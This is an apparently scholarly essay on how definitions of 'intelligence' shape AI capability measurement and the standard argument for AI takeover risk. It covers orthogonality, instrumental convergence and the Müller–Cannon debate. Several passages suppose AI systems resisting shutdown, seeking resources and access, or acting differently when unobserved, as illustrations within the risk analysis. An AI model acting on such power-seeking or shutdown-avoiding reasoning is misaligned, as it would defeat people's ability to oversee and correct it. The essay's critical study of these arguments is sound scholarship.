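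*General capability*, an online essay, argues that no existing measure of AI has a true interval scale, where each extra unit is the same amount of capability, just as each degree Celsius is the same amount of temperature. This seems right, because equal steps in the odds of passing a benchmark are not necessarily equal steps in usefulness or danger. Epoch AI also warns that things people care about may not rise in proportion to its index.

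A high rank also doesn't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

One also cannot simply add people to the scale, because the index estimates difficulty from models' results, and what is hard for a model may be easy for a person. An index fitted to the models of March 2026 would have given ARC-AGI-3 an extremely high difficulty rating, and an ordinary adult who passed it would have received an extremely high capability score. The same adult would fail most graduate-level science questions, which are much easier for models.

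### Reporting a profile

Researchers can also publish the separate scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from a widely used theory of human intelligence, which was itself based on a century of factor analyses. Each ability can contribute up to 10 points.

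| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect the size of GPT-5's lead. If storing long-term memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32 and GPT-4 15, shrinking the lead from 30 points to 17.

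The most common criticism of the total score concerns the zero for memory. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points for speed, and asks whether a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that in a simple average, strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another.

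Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would penalize gaps more heavily, but a single zero would make the whole product zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then tie at zero, although GPT-5 is plainly better. A less severe formula could avoid this, but someone would have to decide how much one ability can make up for another, and that judgement is as open to dispute as the choice of weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has "amnesia". They recommend reporting the profile as well as the total.

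A profile doesn't settle what should count as an ability, though. Developers often make up for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it a very long record of past work to read. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give no credit for it when scoring memory storage, because it hides the weakness and takes too much computation over days or weeks. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what the model itself can do. But someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals should care mainly about whether the work gets done, and an assistant that reads its notes every morning may do it well.

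The list also leans towards understanding. Planning appears only as one part of on-the-spot reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, and a system could in principle score 100 and still do badly on the Remote Labor Index. A profile that covers both definitions of intelligence would therefore need a separate line for long tasks, as in the example with two systems.

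People who use such a profile can choose weights to suit their purposes. A publisher of encyclopedias might give knowledge 80% of the weight and choose the first system in that example, by 78 to 61. A company that needs a system to run a warehouse might give knowledge 20% and choose the second, by 64 to 42.

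## What each definition does to the arguments about AI risk

The publisher and the warehouse company can weight a model's scores by what they need it to do. Anyone asking whether AI could become dangerous also has to consider which abilities matter, but most arguments about the danger refer only to "intelligence". A standard version of the argument has three premises.

1. AI will greatly exceed human intelligence.
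2. High intelligence can go with almost any goal.
3. A far more intelligent system with the wrong goals could take control from people.

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might harm people without being hostile to them, because they might switch it off and they use land and metal that it could turn into paperclips. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that such arguments often combine the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, with instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

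### The argument under each definition

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the third premise needs little defense. Those environments include many in which people try to stop the agent, so a system that is far better than people at achieving goals should usually win. The premise isn't quite true by definition, because an agent can do better on average and still lose in a particular environment where its opponents start with nearly all the resources. A grandmaster who starts without a queen or rooks may lose to a good club player, and Patel argued that much power comes from an office or from other people's trust.

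The first premise therefore needs the most support. It requires evidence that AI will greatly exceed people at things like running organisations, winning allies and recovering from sabotage, and high marks in law and physics exams would not be enough to show that.

If intelligence is information synthesis, those marks count directly, and the first premise is much easier to support. But the third premise becomes an empirical claim. A historian who has studied every coup since 1945 may know better than any colonel how to seize a capital city, but governments rarely worry about her, because she commands no soldiers and doesn't want to rule. To take control, a system that understood the world far better than people would likewise need the ability to choose and carry out actions, access to computers, money or people willing to help it, and a goal that control would serve. LawZero's Scientist AI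 is an attempt to build a system with the understanding but no such goal.

A system that only answers questions could still help somebody else take control, just as the historian could advise a colonel. The result may be equally bad, but the dangerous goals would be the user's.

| Premise | Intelligence as achieving goals | Intelligence as synthesising information |
|---|---|---|
| AI will greatly exceed human intelligence | Needs evidence of success at long, open-ended tasks, including against opposition | Easier to support, with accurate answers on many subjects |
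| High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Easy to defend if designers can replace the goal | Has to allow for systems with no goal, and for knowledge that might change goals |
| A far more intelligent system with the wrong goals could take control | Nearly true by definition, apart from differences in resources | Needs evidence of agency, access and motive |

Some critics think the word "intelligence" obscures the last step of the standard argument, in which a capable AI gains power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), replace the word with two concepts, capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very capable. That forecast may be wrong, but the distinction is useful because anyone who predicts a takeover then has to explain how capability would turn into power.

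### When the meaning changes between premises

An argument is valid only if its words keep the same meanings throughout. Every crane has feathers, and the builders have hired a crane, but it doesn't follow that they have hired something with feathers. Someone could make the same mistake by supporting the first premise with exam results, which show information synthesis, and the third by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Each premise might be true in its own sense, but the conclusion would not follow.

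We can repair the argument by adding the premise that systems far better than people at synthesising information will also be far better at achieving goals. The likelihood of this premise can make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will greatly exceed people at synthesis, and 90% sure that a system far better than people at achieving goals could take control if its goals were wrong. If they treat the two abilities as one, the probability that AI could take control if its goals were wrong is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. If they instead give the added premise a 40% chance, the probability from this line of argument falls to $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.9$, or about 32%.

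The extra premise is plausible, since knowing more usually helps. But the best theoretical evidence for a link between the two abilities, the theorem by Richens and colleagues, supports the converse, that a system able to achieve goals has accurate information.

### What Bostrom and Armstrong mean by "intelligence"

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His definition includes part of information synthesis (prediction) and part of the ability to achieve goals (planning and means-ends reasoning), but not the ability to judge which goals are worth having.

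Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning. He might reliably schedule every painful medical treatment for a Tuesday.

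Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks that even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He would prefer "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the established words but treats "intelligent agent" as another name for "efficient agent". For his purposes, only the agent's ability to achieve its goals in general situations matters, whatever goes on inside it.

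In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition of intelligence is neutral, because calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. They use the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. If "intelligent" is partly praise, a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips sounds like a contradiction, which may explain some of the resistance to the paperclip example. "Efficient" carries less praise, and few people would see a contradiction in calling a machine very efficient at something pointless.

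### Why the orthogonality thesis is easier to defend on this reading

In an agent that maximises expected utility, such as AIXI, the goals are separate from the predictions, so designers could replace the goals without changing anything else. Armstrong therefore considers the orthogonality thesis trivial for agents whose programmers give them a utility function.

Some agents, apparently including neural networks and people, have no separate utility function. For these agents, Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must accept that there is some goal $G$ for which a human society could not build an efficient agent, even with a million years, vast resources and a truthful threat of destruction if it failed. He finds this extraordinarily hard to believe.

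He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to become less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, but not a goal such as making paperclips.

The thesis is harder to defend if intelligence means the full synthesis of information. If there are moral truths, a system that understood everything would know them, and that knowledge might change what it wanted. David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. If he was right, the thesis would survive this objection, but philosophers disagree about whether he was. Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might plan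 superbly while lacking whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts. But an agent without that faculty would be less intelligent by the synthesis definition, so only someone who uses the narrower definition can give the second reply and still call the agent fully intelligent.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their version, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal without questioning it. They argue that the conclusion does not follow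 because each premise needs a different meaning.

They think general intelligence adds the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, so their distinction is not quite the one between achieving goals and synthesising information.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, while the general keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess program is like a very narrow soldier, because it only considers what happens on the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to work out that it could win by other means, or that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think this broadly would not also consider whether winning matters.

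They illustrate this with an imaginary program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a program can consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it can't consider that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than Go. They find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't regard this as a risk from superintelligence.

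### Whether wider thinking leads to better goals

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go program could consider every thought on the list, but it need not accept the claims it considers. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program will correctly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better when it doesn't change the number of wins.

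An AI could also consider changing its goal, but it would have to judge the change by its present goal, the only standard it has. If a paperclip maximiser expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by taking up nature conservation instead, it will keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI can read the maximiser's code and threatens to destroy it unless it adopts conservation, but offers to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal, because doing so produces more paperclips.

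The example of the general seems to support this reply. She gives up a battle to win the war, so she is changing her means. Nothing in the example suggests that wider thinking would lead her to hope the other side wins.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagined a person who is certain that everyone around him is an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race will suffer forever unless white wins a game of Go. He would lie, bribe and rob to help white win, even though he understands honesty as well as anyone. An agent that didn't care about people wouldn't need these beliefs to act the same way.

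Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, a computable but hopelessly slow version of AIXI, as a system that is plainly superintelligent and never changes its goal. A third objected that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, and one of the paper's authors agreed. But that inability supports the AIXI-tl example, because AIXI can consider every computable environment, including those where bribery works, with any reward and without questioning it. Müller and Cannon had doubted that any notion of intelligence could be wide enough to be dangerous and still exclude reflection on goals, but Legg and Hutter's appears to do both. That answers the charge of invalidity, though it leaves open whether real AI systems, whose goals come from training, would be as stable as AIXI.

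Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if three things are true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Only the second is about synthesizing information. He doubts that all three are true but thinks nobody can rule it out, so the possibility should lower estimates of the risk, though not to zero. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, and there is a 30% chance that moral truth would restrain the AI and protect people, the risk falls to 14%. But moral truth might not protect people. If the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized, the AI might replace human beings with something capable of more pleasure.

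### Three meanings in Bostrom's book

James Fodor made the same kind of charge earlier in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of forum posts about Bostrom's 2014 book. Part 1, from December 2018, finds three meanings of "intelligence" in the book and rates how plausible four of the book's claims are under each.

| Claim | Able to do nearly all human mental tasks | A single measurable quantity | Skill at prediction and planning |
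|---|---|---|---|
| AI quickly improves itself far beyond human level | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| AI gains a full set of skills such as hacking, persuasion and research | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| AI could have absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| AI doesn't change its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four claims likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom's argument works only by switching between them.

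The rating for skills under prediction and planning is probably the least well supported. Someone who can predict how a person will react to every possible message, and plan accordingly, has most of what persuasion requires. Predicting what a program will do with every possible input is also a large part of hacking. If the skill is general, as Bostrom's definition says, the last column supports his argument much more strongly.

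On rapid self-improvement, Fodor argues that growth can feed on itself only if there is one quantity to grow. A commenter called this a red herring, because an AI could improve in several ways at once. Some simple mathematics supports the commenter. Let $x$ be an AI's skill at programming and $y$ its judgement about research, and suppose each helps to improve the other:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.2\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 0.8\,x.$$

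With $t$ in years, both skills soon grow in proportion to $e^{0.4t}$, doubling about every 21 months. But if programming didn't improve judgement, $y$ would stay constant and $x$ would grow only linearly. Explosive growth therefore requires abilities that strengthen one another rather than a single quantity called intelligence, and a definition can't establish that they do.

Fodor also finds it extraordinarily unlikely that a system could be excellent at moral reasoning, poetry and self-criticism and still want only paperclips. The same commenter answered that famous intellectuals have combined a deep knowledge of literature and philosophy with terrible desires. These cases show that such knowledge doesn't guarantee good goals, but human goals vary too little for them to be much evidence about whether a system like that could want only paperclips.

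### From possible goals to likely ones

The meaning of "can" may change too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, objects that writers on AI risk defend the claim that bad goals are possible, then rely on a stronger claim about which goals AI will probably have. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility. Knowing that bad goals are possible doesn't tell us how likely a particular AI is to have them.

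The possibility that an intelligent system could have harmful goals strongly supports the conclusion that the risk is above zero, but showing that the risk is large takes evidence about which goals training tends to produce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because an organism's intelligence isn't separate from its values. In its account, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

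That is a good reason to expect that an AI's goals will not be random. But values that develop together with intelligence can still be bad for someone else, just as a cat's interest in mice is bad for the mice even though it evolved together with the cat's hunting skill.

### Hardness instead of intelligence

The engineer Keith Adams (2026) objects to the whole debate in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence", so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. He would rather discuss hardness, which computational complexity theory defines by how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. No program can solve every large case of a hard problem efficiently, however clever the program or its designer.

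One of Adams's examples is finding the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 25 cities there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible tours, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about ten million years. Better methods exist, but he notes that nobody knows one that is efficient in every case. He suggests that engineers confine AI with such problems, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

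His claim that there is no formal concept of intelligence is mistaken. Legg and Hutter's measure is one, and Leike and Hutter have proved theorems about it. The measure has serious faults as a way to measure intelligence, but it gives the word an exact definition.

Hard problems are also less of an obstacle in practice than the theory may suggest. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, researchers found a route between all those bars and proved that it is the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes a tour of places around the world that is at most 0.0471% longer than the best possible, or at most 471 extra metres for every 1,000 kilometres.

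Solving a hard problem exactly can still take a lot of computation. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that an exact tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of processor time, spread over 18 months on many processors. But an AI supplying those pubs would not need the shortest route. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that hardness results mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem as the cases grow without limit.

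The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a better argument from hardness in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published on his blog. Pinker says that greater speed helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. Aaronson, who had imagined a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original, replied that it would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts as well as the extra speed.

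Ten more choices may also be enough. In a contest, both sides face the same hard problems, and one needs only to handle them better than the other. Perfect play in chess is far beyond any computer, but computers still beat human players. Gwern similarly argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionately large returns.

Complexity theory is still somewhat useful for reasoning about AI. A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI* calls it a decent heuristic, especially when it covers typical cases and approximate answers. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case, so a good cipher might well stop even a very capable AI from reading a file. It would not stop the AI from persuading somebody to hand over the key. Hardness is a property of problems, so we can't use it to determine which of two systems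 would be better at persuading people.

### The argument without the word

In a comment on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a reader asked the author to avoid the word "intelligence" and name a specific capability that machines would need before they could take over. The author replied that semantics is substantial because it is meaning. That is true, but the reader's request is still a good way to find out which claims are in dispute. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) similarly restates the second premise as: an optimiser of any possible power could pursue any state of the world.

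Pinker thinks a vague idea of intelligence makes superintelligence seem more plausible than it is. In his view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and "superintelligence" is like Superman's "superpower", an imaginary bundle of abilities with no single mechanism behind it. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, responds by asking what happens when devices can do everything important that people can do, much better. His question doesn't assume a single mechanism or a linear scale, because devices with a large collection of separate abilities would also fit that description.

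Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals also avoids questions about what intelligence is. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) objects that Bostrom and others reduce intelligence to performance, and argues that true intelligence is a way of existing. Even if that is right, a machine without true intelligence could still outwit everyone who tried to switch it off.

Without the word, the argument might go as follows.

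1. Developers will build systems that plan and act much better than people in most important activities, including when people oppose them.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Those systems will have or gain enough access and resources to take control before people can stop them.

The first claim needs evidence from long tasks in changing conditions, with opponents who adapt. The Remote Labor Index tests finished work, but it includes no opponents trying to make the agent fail. The claim may also be stronger than the argument requires. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* says its account covers narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular areas, so a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion might be dangerous enough even if it was very bad at unrelated tasks such as cooking.

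To assess the second claim, researchers need to know which goals training produces and whether those goals last. They could test whether a system keeps pursuing an outcome after its instructions change, or behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching. Everitt and colleagues' tests of goal-directedness don't show this, because they measure how fully a model pursues a goal it is given.

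The third claim depends partly on what companies and governments do. Relevant evidence would include which accounts and machines AI systems can use, how much they can do without approval, and how quickly people could notice a problem and withdraw the systems' access. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect a capable system with a long-term goal to seek more access, but it doesn't show that the system would succeed.
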